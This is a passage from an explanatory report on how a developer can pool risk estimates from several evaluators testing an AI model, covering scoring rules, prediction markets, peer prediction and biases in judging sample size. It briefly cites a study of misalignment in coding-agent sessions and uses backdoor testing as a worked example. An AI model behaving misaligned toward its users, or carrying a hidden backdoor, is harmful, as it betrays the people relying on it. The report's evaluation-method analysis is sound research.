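Chen and colleagues prove that some error is unavoidable, using a dilemma much like the developer's. Suppose one evaluator puts the risk of failure at 5/6 and another puts it at 1/6. If the model fails either never or on five sixths of runs, the evaluator who reports 5/6 has seen conclusive proof of the higher rate and the other has found no such proof, so the right answer is 5/6. If the model instead fails either on one sixth of runs or on all of them, the report of 1/6 is the conclusive one, and the right answer is 1/6. A developer who can't tell which situation applies does best to answer 50%, which is off by 33 points in both.

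A record of past reports can help the developer because, over many models, calibrated evaluators' reports average out to the prior. For fixed yes-or-no facts and independent evidence, the prior is all she was missing, so she can pool the reports perfectly. Chen and colleagues show that when the possible failure rates are also unknown, the worst-case average squared gap is at least 0.0225, even if she knows the full distribution of each evaluator's past reports.

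### A pooling rule for each scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, choose the pooling formula to match the payment formula. For each expert, they take the difference between the payment if the run fails and the payment if it passes. Under the Brier score as the developer pays it, 2rx − r², the difference for a report of r is 2r. (Under the plain negative squared error it would be 2r − 1, which leads to the same pooled estimate.) Under the logarithmic score, it is log r − log(1 − r), which is the log-odds of r. The pooled estimate is the one whose difference equals the weighted average of the experts' differences. This gives the linear average under the Brier score and the log-odds average under the logarithmic score.

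Suppose a customer pays the developer $1,000 per unit of Brier score for her forecast. The developer hires A and C and pays each of them half of what their own report would earn at that rate. If she reports 12%, she makes $6.40 whether the run passes or fails. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that any other report would lower her profit for at least one of the two results.

But a guaranteed profit doesn't mean a forecast is accurate, and she would make the same $6.40 if B took A's place. The arithmetic also gives evaluators a reason to collude. If A and C each receive a full Brier score and agree beforehand to report 12%, they earn $12.80 more between them whatever happens, and the developer doesn't even learn that they disagreed.

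A linear average can account for the hidden amount of testing only through its weights. To get the right answer, the developer would have to give the 20% report a weight of 7% if it came from A and 64% if it came from B. Neyman and Roughgarden show how she could learn weights by adjusting them slightly after each result in the direction that would have improved her score. For bounded scores such as Brier, her total shortfall compared with the best fixed weights grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, so her average shortfall per question shrinks toward zero. This works well if B always tests more than A, but no fixed weights will suit them if they take turns being the more thorough tester.

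### Seventy models and 1,121 pairs

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tried many of these rules on language models' forecasts of real events. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that continually collects questions about the future from prediction markets, forecasting sites and data sets. Their data contained 22,162 yes-or-no questions, counting the parts of combined questions separately. The forecasts date from July 2024 to June 2026, and the last questions resolved in September 2026.

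Peng and colleagues compared 70 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 16 overlapping groups. Each group had 7 to 18 models that had all answered the same set of at least 1,000 questions. The researchers used half of these questions to learn weights and the other half to test the results. In each group, they set aside the model with the lowest squared error on the test half and tested whether any two of the weaker models combined could match it.

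The learned linear rule multiplies each forecast by its own weight and adds the results, capping the total at 100%. The weights can't be negative, but they don't have to sum to one. The learned log-odds rule does the same with log-odds. The other rules need no training.

| Rule | Groups where some pair matched the best model (of 16) | Pairs that matched it (of 1,121) | Pairs at least as good as both members |
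|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 11 | 315 | 1,073 |
| Learned log-odds | 8 | 84 | 1,022 |
| Linear average | 8 | 70 | 736 |
| Log-odds average | 8 | 52 | 689 |
| Precision weights | 10 | 48 | 658 |
| Product of odds to the power 0.56 | 9 | 44 | 605 |
| Average as the prior | 5 | 40 | 600 |
| Tuned estimate of the prior | 6 | 36 | 622 |

Precision weights, which treat an extreme forecast as a sign of better information, did not reliably beat simple averaging. With precision weights, two more groups had at least one successful pair, but fewer pairs succeeded overall. When Peng and colleagues required at least 4,000 shared questions, which left nine groups and 97 pairs, simple averaging succeeded for 12 pairs across four groups, and precision weights for 6 pairs across three. A language model's forecast of 4% may reflect very good information or just overconfidence, and readers can't tell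 which from the number alone.

The algebra above also helps explain why precision weights did better than the rule that uses the average as the prior. The two can differ only on questions where the models were more than 40 points apart. On those questions, the square roots make the precision weights more equal, which usually brings the result closer to a plain average. The whole advantage of precision weights therefore comes from questions where they depend less than the other rule does on how extreme a forecast is.

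Learning the weights helped much more. The learned linear rule had a lower error than simple averaging for 85% of pairs. In one group, the best single model, Claude 3 Opus, had an average squared error of 0.180. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large together had an error of 0.152, at a third of the price per input token. Adding more models helped little. The number of successful groups rose from 11 to 12 with three models and fell back to 11 with four or five. Peng and colleagues report that Douven, using fifteen models, also found that learned rules beat the classical ones.

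Some of this gain came from correcting a tendency to give probabilities that were too high, which has little to do with pooling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weight was 0.45 and Mistral Large's was 0.23, so if both forecast 50%, the pooled forecast was 34%. In one group of finance questions, the best "pair" used a weight of zero for its second model and roughly halved the first model's forecasts.

Peng and colleagues checked for this by recalibrating each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, so combining forecasts seems to add something beyond recalibration. However, they didn't recalibrate the strongest model, which would have been a fairer comparison for the pair.

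They also picked the best pair in each group, from as many as 136 candidates, after seeing the test results. The 11 successful groups therefore show that a good pair existed, but not that anyone could have chosen it in advance. Of all pairs, 28% succeeded, which is a better estimate of a developer's chance of success when picking one at random.

A developer with human evaluators will usually have less data for learning weights. Peng and colleagues had at least 500 resolved questions in each group to learn two weights, and few testing firms will have reported on 500 models. A weight learned this way also reflects the firm's usual work rather than the number of tests behind its current report.

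### Letting evaluators revise a public forecast

The developer could also leave the pooling to the evaluators. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, which many prediction markets use, she posts a starting forecast and evaluators revise it in turn. Each evaluator receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

Suppose the developer starts at 50% and pays $1,000 per unit of improvement in the Brier score. If A moves the forecast to 20%, A gains $210 if the fresh run passes and loses $390 if it fails, so A expects to gain $90. If C then moves it to 5.2%, C gains $37 or loses $259, and expects to gain about $22. Each payment is based on the change from the previous score, so the developer pays only for the total improvement from 50%, which is at most $250 however many people take part.

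To get to 5.2%, though, C has to know that A ran 8 tests. If B rather than A moved the forecast to 20%, C should move it to 14.2%. The public forecast is a single probability, so C faces the problem the developer hoped to avoid. If C ignores the earlier forecast and moves it to 4%, A's work is lost. Neyman and Roughgarden note that when experts don't learn from one another, the final forecast reflects only the beliefs of whoever moved last.

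Evaluators who can report more than once may also gain by waiting. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which each clue about a quantity is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount. Anyone who sees one clue of each kind can average them to get the exact answer. An expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert reveals Sunday's clue, there is a 50% chance that everyone will know the answer on Monday. If the expert keeps quiet, they have a 75% chance of being the one to announce the answer on Tuesday, which is worth more under the logarithmic score.

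Something similar can happen with test results. If A had seen four failures in eight tests, A's estimate would be 50%, the same as the starting forecast, so A would earn nothing by moving first. A could expect to earn about 48 cents by waiting for C to post an estimate based on 48 tests and then correcting it. That is very little, but it would still favor waiting, and C would have to make its estimate without A's eight tests.

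Ban describes earlier work showing that experts will be prompt and honest if their evidence is independent given the outcome and the market uses the logarithmic score. Tests for a backdoor can meet the independence condition if the market pays on whether the backdoor exists. Tests of a failure rate don't meet it, because they are independent given the rate but not given the result of one fresh run. With the Brier score, Ban finds that experts whose evidence follows Normal distributions never do best by being honest from the start if they can predict again later.

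Ban considers three remedies. The developer can pay everyone the score of the final forecast, but then people who know nothing get paid too, and nobody has a reason to hurry. She can pay each evaluator only their lowest score, which discourages them from predicting twice but also from reporting new evidence. Ban prefers the third remedy, making later predictions count for less. With a steep enough discount, experts again have reason to report honestly and promptly in all the Normal cases except those where one expert's clue completely determines the other's. But Ban's experts receive their clues on a fixed timetable, while evaluators decide how long to test, so a steep discount could lead B to stop after eight tests.

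## Evaluators who shared tests or used different test sets

Suppose two evaluators both analyze C's log of 48 runs with one failure. Each reports a 4% risk and a match probability of 92.47%, so the developer credits each with 48 tests and pools them as 2 failures in 96. Her estimate falls to 3/98, or 3.1%, although the log supports only 4%. If a third evaluator reads the same log and B reports too, she gets

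(20 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 3)/(100 + 50 + 50 + 50 − 6) = 23/244, or 9.4%.

That is below her 10% standard, so she releases the model. B's tests and a single copy of C's log would have given 14.2%.

No question about fresh runs would have warned her, because an evaluator's predictions for those runs depend only on the results that evaluator has seen. The predictions would be the same whether a colleague had read the same log or run 48 other tests with the same results.

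If she learns of the overlap some other way, she can correct for it as she does for the prior, because anything all the evaluators share should count once, whether it consists of imaginary or real tests. In the pooling rule, she replaces the prior's estimate and count with the estimate and total count of the shared record (here 4% and 50).

### Test sets with different failure rates

Evaluators who share no tests can still mislead her if each wrote their own prompts, because some sets of prompts are harder than others. Let μ be the average failure rate across all the test sets evaluators might use, and suppose the failure rates of individual sets vary around μ with standard deviation τ.

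An evaluator who runs n tests on one set will see a share of failures that differs from μ for two reasons. The set's own rate differs from μ, which adds τ² to the variance. The results also vary by chance around the set's rate θ, which adds θ(1 − θ)/n. Averaged over sets, that second part is [μ(1 − μ) − τ²]/n, because the average of θ² is μ² + τ². The total variance is therefore

τ² + [μ(1 − μ) − τ²]/n.

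If each test came from a different, randomly chosen set, the average result of n tests would have a variance of only μ(1 − μ)/n. Dividing μ(1 − μ) by the actual variance gives the number of such tests needed to match the variance of the evaluator's average.

With a rate of 10% and a τ of 0.05, the variance for a hundred tests is 0.0025 + 0.0875/100, or 0.003375. The hundred tests are worth 0.09/0.003375, or 26.7. With unlimited tests the second term disappears, and they are worth 0.09/0.0025, or 36. (This is the same correction as for clustered prompts, with a correlation of 1/36.)

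| Tests on one set | Worth if τ is 2 points | Worth if τ is 5 points | Worth if τ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| 48 | 39.7 | 20.8 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 69.4 | 26.7 | 8.3 |
| Unlimited | 225 | 36 | 9 |

Evaluators can avoid most of this loss by spreading their tests across several test sets. With a τ of 5 points, ten tests on each of ten sets give as much information as 80 independent tests, three times as much as a hundred tests on one set.

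The correction also makes the evaluators' weights more equal. B saw 19 failures in 98 tests and C saw 1 in 48. The gap between their failure rates is nearly three times the standard error expected if both had tested the same thing, so the developer has some reason to think they didn't. Ignoring the prior, pooling their tests gives a failure rate of 13.7%. If τ is 5 points, B's tests count as about 32 tests and C's as about 24, and the weighted estimate falls to 12.0%. With unlimited tests on each set, the developer should give the two observed rates equal weight.

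She needs a value for τ to do any of this, and τ can be large. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that misalignment in a coding session was 18.3 percentage points more likely if the previous session in the same repository had also gone wrong. If lasting differences between repositories explain that whole gap, the correlation within a repository is 0.183, and the misalignment rates of different repositories have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. In that case, even an unlimited number of sessions from one repository would give her no more information about the overall rate than five or six sessions from separate repositories. Consecutive sessions may also resemble each other because a developer is still working on the same problem, in which case the true rates would vary less between repositories.

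#### Where the fresh runs should come from

The developer wants to know how often the model will fail across all the situations in which people will use it, so her fresh runs should come from that whole range. If she asks the match question, she should also draw the two runs from two different sets. Take an evaluator who has run 100 tests on one set, sees a risk of about 10% and knows that τ is 5 points. Leaving the prior aside, the match formula gives roughly these total counts:

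| Source of the two fresh runs | Total count recovered |
|---|---|
| The evaluator's own test set | 100 |
| One new set for both runs | 14 |
| A different new set for each run | 26 |

Only the last figure measures how much the evaluator knows about the average rate. Two runs from the same new set match too often, much as two runs of the same prompt do.

The developer should announce where her fresh runs will come from before anyone starts testing. Suppose one evaluator tested thoroughly on a set where the model fails 5% of the time, and another tested on a set where it fails 15% of the time. If the developer takes her fresh runs from the second set and pays by the Brier score at $1,000 per unit, the first evaluator earns $12.50 per run on average and the second earns $22.50, even though both worked equally hard and reported what they saw. Evaluators who know in advance that she will draw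 new sets at random will still be affected by luck, but it evens out over many models, and they have a reason to spread their own tests across many sets. If they don't know, they have to guess which prompts she will use. Anyone who expects her to choose prompts that rarely cause failures will do best by reporting a low risk, however the model behaves on other prompts.

### Asking evaluators to predict one another

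Evaluators often know what they have in common even when the developer doesn't. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) use this knowledge by asking each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the average of everyone else's estimates.

The second answer can expose the double counting of C's log. If two evaluators know they read the same log, each expects the other to report exactly 4%. If they had run 48 tests each, they would share only the uniform prior. An evaluator who reports 4% would then expect a colleague's test results to average 4% too, but would also expect the prior to pull the colleague's report up a little, to 5.8%. (This works only if the evaluators know about the overlap. If two firms unknowingly bought the same prompts from a supplier, the developer would have to compare their logs.)

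In Palley and Soll's basic model, everyone sees the same shared record and each person also has an equal number of private tests. Let s be the failure rate in the shared record, including the prior, and let w be the private tests' share of an evaluator's total count. An evaluator whose private tests failed at rate t reports

f = (1 − w)s + wt.

Since the evaluator's best guess about a colleague's private results is their own estimate f, they predict that the others will report

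g = (1 − w)s + wf.

The shared record therefore has more influence on the predictions than on the estimates. If the average prediction is below the average estimate, the shared record must be lowering the estimates, and the developer should raise her own.

Suppose ten evaluators have all read C's log and each has run 50 private tests. The shared record has a total count of 50 and a rate of 4%, and w is one half. The private tests produce 70 failures in 500, or 14%. The ten estimates average 9%, below the developer's 10% standard, and the ten predictions average 6.5%. The correct estimate counts the shared record only once and is (2 + 70)/(50 + 500), or 13.1%.

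If she relied on the match question alone, her estimate would be worse than the plain average. She would correctly recover a total count of 100 for each evaluator, but adding those counts would include C's log ten times and give 8.2%.

The predictions let her separate the private tests from the shared ones. An evaluator who saw 9 failures in the private tests reports 11% and predicts 7.5% for the others, while one who saw 5 reports 7% and predicts 5.5%. Their predictions differ by 2 points and their estimates by 4, so the ratio w is one half, which means that half of each evaluator's 100 tests are private. From w and the two averages, she can work out that the shared rate is 4% and the private rate 14%, and pool them correctly.

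Real answers are noisier than this, and a small error in w can cause a large error in the result. Palley and Soll therefore also propose a cautious version, the minimal pivot, which needs only the averages:

average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction).

Here it gives 11.5%, which is still too low but enough to stop the release. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, doubles the adjustment, which gives 14%. He proves that in large crowds doubling never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average, and that any larger multiple sometimes does.

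The doubled pivot is risky for the developer because she rarely has many evaluators. With three evaluators and the same percentages, the correct estimate is (2 + 21)/(50 + 150), or 11.5%. The minimal pivot gives this estimate, while the doubled pivot is as far off as the average. With two evaluators, the correct estimate is 10.7%, and the doubled pivot is further off than the unadjusted average.

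She can pay for each prediction according to its Brier score, measured against the average that the others actually report. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, proves that if everyone else answers both questions honestly, no one can expect to gain by answering dishonestly.

#### What happened with real coins

Palley and Soll tested the method online with biased coin flips, which closely resemble pass/fail tests. People saw a shared sample of flips, and some or all of them also saw another sample. They then estimated how many heads would come up in 100 new flips and predicted the average of the others' estimates. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points from Rilling's analysis of the data.

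| Who saw extra flips | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Doubled pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, each a different sample | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Some people, each a different sample | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Some people, all the same sample | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gain was smallest when the extra sample was itself shared, because the average of the private information then doesn't converge to the true rate, no matter how many people take part.

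The method also helped less when a coin nearly always landed the same way. Palley and Soll found that people's estimates and their predictions of others' estimates both drifted toward 50%, perhaps because people already believed that coins are fair. Most safety tests look for rare failures, so a developer should expect less improvement than these averages suggest. When rates are near zero, the formula can even produce a negative estimate. If evaluators report 1% on average and expect the others to report 3%, the minimal pivot is −1%, which the developer would have to round up to zero.

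Peker uses the same two answers differently. He counts how many people predicted an average higher than the actual one. If 20% did, he takes the 80th percentile of the crowd's estimates. On the coins, this method had the lowest error of those he compared when the crowd was larger than 30, so it suits a survey better than a panel of testing firms.

### The surprisingly popular answer

For yes-or-no questions, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking people for their answer and for the percentage of others who will agree with them. The pooled answer is the one that is more popular than people predicted. Peker describes how they tested this with questions about whether a US state's largest city is its capital. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who know it is Harrisburg also know that others get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes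 than people predict, which makes it the pooled answer even if most people vote "yes".

The same thing can happen with a test that misses most backdoors. Suppose it flags 40% of the time if there is a backdoor and 5% of the time if there isn't, and the prior chance of a backdoor is 20%. An evaluator who sees a flag puts the chance at 67% and votes yes, while one who doesn't puts it at 14% and votes no. If there is a backdoor, only about 40% of a large group will vote yes, and the majority will be wrong.

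Evaluators who saw a flag expect 28% of the others to vote yes, and the rest expect 10%. These predictions average 17%, well below the actual 40%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. If the model were clean, 5% would vote yes and the average prediction would be 11%, so "no" would be surprisingly popular. The method works because every prediction is a weighted average of the two possible vote shares, 40% and 5%, so the average prediction has to lie between them. The actual share in a large group will be close to one or the other. The developer doesn't need to know the prior or how accurate the test is.

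With few evaluators, the actual share may be far from both. If five evaluators test a clean model, there is a 23% chance that at least one sees a false flag, and one "yes" vote out of five is enough to make that answer surprisingly popular.

### Paying when there is nothing to check

All the payments for risk estimates described so far depend on a fresh run. Sometimes the developer can't do one, because she has withdrawn the model or the question is about a catastrophe decades away. Peer prediction instead pays people by comparing their reports with one another. Frongillo and Waggoner trace the name to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues.

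The simplest scheme pays evaluators for agreeing with each other. Suppose two evaluators independently judge whether a model's answers are harmful, half of the answers are harmful, and each evaluator is right 80% of the time. If both are honest, they agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so at a dollar per agreement each earns an average of 68 cents per answer. If both call every answer safe without reading it, they always agree, and each earns a dollar per answer.

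According to Frongillo and Waggoner, an important line of work since Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) involves asking everyone many questions and comparing their whole sets of answers. For example, the developer can pay a dollar when two evaluators agree about the same answer and deduct a dollar when one evaluator's verdict on one answer matches the other's verdict on a different answer. Evaluators who call everything safe now earn nothing, while honest evaluators earn 18 cents on average (0.68 − 0.50).

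But evaluators can still coordinate on an obvious feature of the answers, such as length. If half of the answers are longer than 200 words, and both evaluators call those harmful and the rest harmless, they always agree when they judge the same answer and agree half the time when they judge different ones. They earn 50 cents each, nearly three times as much as honest evaluators, and the developer learns only which answers were long.

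#### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme of this kind for forecasts that nobody can check. The scheme divides forecasters with strong records into independent groups and pays each forecaster for predicting another group's median forecast.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the coordination problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three agree, so any of these answers works if everyone gives it. But if Bob and Charlie know that one participant always does the serious modeling, they have to do it too. Karger and colleagues hope to create this situation by recruiting people who care about their reputations, hiding who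 is on which team and judging the written reasoning.

Private evidence is a harder problem. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who has read an untranslated article and does best to ignore it, because the other team has probably missed it. They propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

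Large teams wouldn't help with hidden tests, because nobody comes across another firm's private results by chance. Suppose the evaluator above, who believes the risk is 11% and expects the others to report 7.5% on average, is paid only for matching them. The evaluator then reports 7.5%. If the others reason the same way, their reports also move toward the shared record, and the best reply becomes 5.75%. Each further step halves the distance to 4%, so the only stable outcome is for everyone to report the 4% from C's log, and their 500 private tests have no effect. Karger and colleagues cite a result by Waggoner and Chen that paying for agreement gets people to report what they know in common, but their own model avoids the problem by assuming a flat prior and no other shared evidence, so each forecaster's private evidence is also the best guide to what the others will say.

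In their experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten sets of figures due later that month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three incentives. One group competed for $100 prizes under a Brier-type score based on the outcomes, another competed to match a panel of 17 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), and a control group received prizes by lottery. On the main measure, a standardized error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the controls. On a measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group scored on outcomes did somewhat better than the group scored against the panel, −0.61 against −0.51.

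*Reciprocal Scoring* presents this as evidence for the method, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the design is closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the outcome. Participants predicted the answers of superforecasters whom the researchers paid for accuracy. Because participants weren't predicting one another's answers, they had no chance to settle on a shared low-effort answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would.

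### Forecasts of human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, both superforecasters and experts. Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. For questions about years after 2030, their scores depended on how accurately they predicted the others' forecasts.

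People who were good at this gave much lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares how the best and worst fifths of each group estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put it at 0.4% and the worst at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. For extinction caused by AI, Hadshar reports that the median expert said 3%, while the best fifth of AI experts said 0.24%.

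There is little evidence that the lower figures are more reliable. The best fifth of AI experts was five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Anyone who puts extinction at 32% and expects broad agreement will score badly when most people say a few percent, whether or not 32% is right.

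In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute analyzed 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers and found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. The experts had been worse than the superforecasters at forecasting other people's opinions.

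## Whether people and AI models report the weight of their evidence accurately

Every method for inferring a hidden test count assumes that evaluators adjust their confidence to the number of tests as Bayes' rule requires. If B feels no surer after 98 tests than A does after 8, the developer will infer the wrong count from B's report, even if B is honest. This kind of mistake is common, and psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly with coins and colored balls.

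### Coins spun between 3 and 33 times

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment in 1992. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the design and figures from an earlier draft. Sixteen Stanford students imagined a coin that lands on one side in three spins out of five, but they didn't know which side. They saw 12 records of spins, all with more heads than tails, and for each one gave the probability that the coin favored heads. The student whose answers came closest to the correct ones won $20.

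This is a yes-or-no question like the one about the backdoor, so only the lead of heads over tails matters. Each extra head multiplies the odds by 1.5, and leads of one, three and five heads justify answers of 60%, 77% and 88%, however many spins it took to get there. The students' median answers were quite different:

| Correct answer | 3 spins | 5 spins | 9 spins | 17 spins | 33 spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
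| 60% | 63% | 60% | 55% | 54.5% | not asked |
| 77% | 85% | 80% | 66.9% | 59.5% | not asked |
| 88% | not asked | 92.5% | 77% | 64.5% | 60% |

The students looked mainly at the proportion of heads. Five heads out of five impressed them more than 19 out of 33, although both records have a lead of five. Griffin and Tversky call the proportion the strength of the evidence and the sample size its weight. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds should grow in direct proportion to each. The students' log-odds grew in proportion to strength, but only as the number of spins to the power 0.17. With the same proportion of heads, twelve times as many spins multiplied their log-odds by about 1.5 instead of 12.

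The developer can pool reports on a yes-or-no question without knowing the test counts only if each report accurately reflects the evidence behind it. The median student answered 60% both after 3 heads in 5 spins and after 19 in 33, so a report of 60% could mean that the evidence justifies 60% or 88%. Suppose two evaluators each see a separate record of 19 heads and 14 tails and report 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, but the two records together contain ten more heads than tails and justify 98%. If each evaluator instead sees three heads in three spins and reports 85%, the pooled estimate is 97%, which is too high because the two records justify 92%.

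Sixteen students are a small sample, and not all later work agrees with the pattern. *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (Benjamin, 2019) reviewed the experiments on belief updating and concluded that people usually infer too little from evidence, even when the sample is small. That conflicts with the left side of the table, where the students were overconfident, but not with the right side. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) reported two experiments in laboratory markets, where strength and weight affected trading, prices and wealth as well as confidence. Letting evaluators bet against one another may therefore not remove the problem.

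According to *How People Use Statistics* (2023), people neglect sample size because their attention goes to whatever stands out in a problem, and they use only the statistics attached to it. When the paper's experiments changed which features stood out, people's errors changed as predicted. If this explanation is right, an evaluator's sensitivity to sample size isn't fixed, and evaluators might answer differently on a reporting form that starts with the number of tests than on one that starts with the failure rate.

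### Predicting what a large batch will do

In the methods for failure rates, the developer instead asks evaluators to predict the results of fresh runs, and infers how much they know from the spread of their predictions. To answer well, evaluators need to understand how much luck can change the result of a batch.

Many people underestimate how much luck averages out in a large sample. Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond (2016) named this "non-belief in the law of large numbers". In the extreme case, people think the share of heads varies as much in a thousand flips as in ten.

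Consider an evaluator who knows that the failure rate is exactly 20%, but who expects the share of failures in 100 fresh runs to vary as much as in ten. The correct standard deviation is 4.0 failures, and this evaluator gives 12.6. That happens to be the correct answer for A, so the developer recovers a total count of 10 for someone whose knowledge of the rate is perfect. The bias therefore makes recovered counts too low, and it does the most damage to the evaluators who know most:

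| Evaluator | True total count | Count recovered from a batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4.8 |
| C | 50 | 8.2 |
| B | 100 | 9.0 |

These figures assume that the evaluators learned correctly from their own tests and made the mistake only about the fresh batch. If they also underrated how much they had learned from 98 tests, the recovered counts would be even lower. With the recovered counts, C gets nearly as much weight as B, so pooling the two gives 7.4% instead of 14.2%, and the developer would release the model.

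The real bias may be much milder. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) paid people to estimate how often various results had come up in a million simulated sets of coin flips. Of the sets of 1,000 flips, 43% had fewer than 488 heads or more than 512, and the average estimate was 53%. If an evaluator who knew the rate exactly made an error of that size about 1,000 fresh runs, the developer would calculate a total count of about 1,700, which would hardly matter for B. But this calculation fits a bell curve to the outer ranges alone, and participants also gave too much probability to the middle range, from 497 to 503 heads.

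The answers also depended on how the researchers divided up the possible results. Exactly 5 heads in 10 flips has a probability of 24.6%. In the first experiment, participants gave it 20% on average when they had to assign a probability to each of the 11 possible numbers of heads, and 39% when the only categories were 5 heads and anything else. People seem to start by spreading probability evenly over whatever categories they see. This is a serious problem for a developer who asks about a batch of 100 runs, because an evaluator who gave equal probability to every number of failures from 0 to 100 would be restating the uniform prior, as if they had run no tests.

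Asking about only two fresh runs avoids most of the trouble with large samples. After adjusting for the effect of the categories, Benjamin and colleagues found that people's beliefs about sets of ten flips were reasonably accurate. But asking about two runs introduces the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result becomes less likely after it has just happened. After nine heads in a row, participants on average put the chance of another head at 32% to 37%. Fewer than half of the participants seemed to think this way. In a representative German survey that Benjamin describes, 21% of people made the error about a coin and 60% answered correctly.

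The gambler's fallacy lowers the match probability, so it makes recovered counts too high or nonsensical. A's correct answer is 70.9%, and any answer below 68% gives a negative count. Even a slight belief in the fallacy would push A's answer below 68%, and B's answer, at 68.3%, is already close to that threshold.

Another weakness of paying on a larger batch is that people may not realize its total is easier to predict. Tversky describes an experiment by Kunda and Nisbett about two schoolboys who take weekly spelling tests. People were told that one boy had outscored the other, either on a single test or on the total of twenty, and estimated the chance that he would do so again, either on one later test or on the total of twenty. Most (69%) expected a prediction based on twenty past tests to be more reliable than one based on a single test. Only 19% saw that the total of twenty future tests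 is also easier to predict than a single result.

### When evaluators half use the prior

Pooling also requires the developer to remove the extra copies of the prior, which works only if the evaluators included the prior in their estimates. People often give the prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, 40 students estimated the probability that a coin was biased toward heads, knowing the prior probability. Five heads in ten spins is no evidence either way, so their answers should have matched the prior. Instead, the median answer was 60% when the prior was 90%, and 22.5% when the prior was 10%.

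*The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* reports a much larger test. Two boxes held different mixtures of red and blue balls. A computer picked a box with a known probability and drew one ball, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the left box. Each of the 291 participants answered 60 such questions. Leaving out the questions with even priors, where base-rate neglect makes no difference, their answers divided as follows:

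| Type of answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Correct by Bayes' rule | 12.4% |
| Ignored the prior completely | 5.4% |
| Between these two | 25.1% |
| Outside that range | 57.1% |

Nearly 19% of all answers simply repeated the prior, which is the opposite mistake.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave the prior, on a scale where 1 is correct and 0 means ignoring it. The average was 0.45. To see what this does to pooling, let λ be that weight. An evaluator's reported odds are then the odds their evidence supports, multiplied by the prior odds to the power λ. The product of m reports contains mλ copies of the prior, and the developer wants one, so

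pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ / o₀^(mλ − 1).

With λ equal to 1, this is the usual rule. In the example with a 10% prior chance of a backdoor, two evaluators each see one flag from a test that is right 80% of the time. With a λ of 0.45, each reports 60% instead of 30.8%. The correct pooled answer is 64%. If the developer divides out a full copy of the prior as usual, she gets 95%. If she just multiplies the odds, she gets 69%, because each report contains about half the prior and the two together contain roughly one copy.

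The surprising benefit in the paper's title arises when two experts each give the prior exactly half its proper weight (λ = 1/2). Multiplying their odds then counts the prior once, which gives the right answer without anyone having to know the prior. The benefit doesn't extend to larger groups, because multiplying the odds of ten such evaluators would count the prior five times.

If evaluators leave the prior out of their failure rates, the developer will subtract tests that nobody counted. Suppose A and C ignored the two imaginary tests and reported 1 failure in 8 tests and 1 in 48. The developer would add these up, subtract one copy of the prior (1 failure in 2 tests), and get 1/54, or 1.9%, when the correct estimate is 5.2%. If neither evaluator had seen a failure, she would get minus one failure in 54 tests.

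In the experiment, errors in participants' answers affected the pooled estimate much more than the choice between two pooling formulas did. The researchers paired up participants' answers and measured the average squared gap between the pooled estimate and the ideal one. With real answers, the gap was 0.0627 for the plain average and 0.0638 for the rule that uses the average as a stand-in for the prior. With correct Bayesian answers, the gaps fell to 0.0091 and 0.0076, respectively.

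### Explaining the payment, or asking for two guesses

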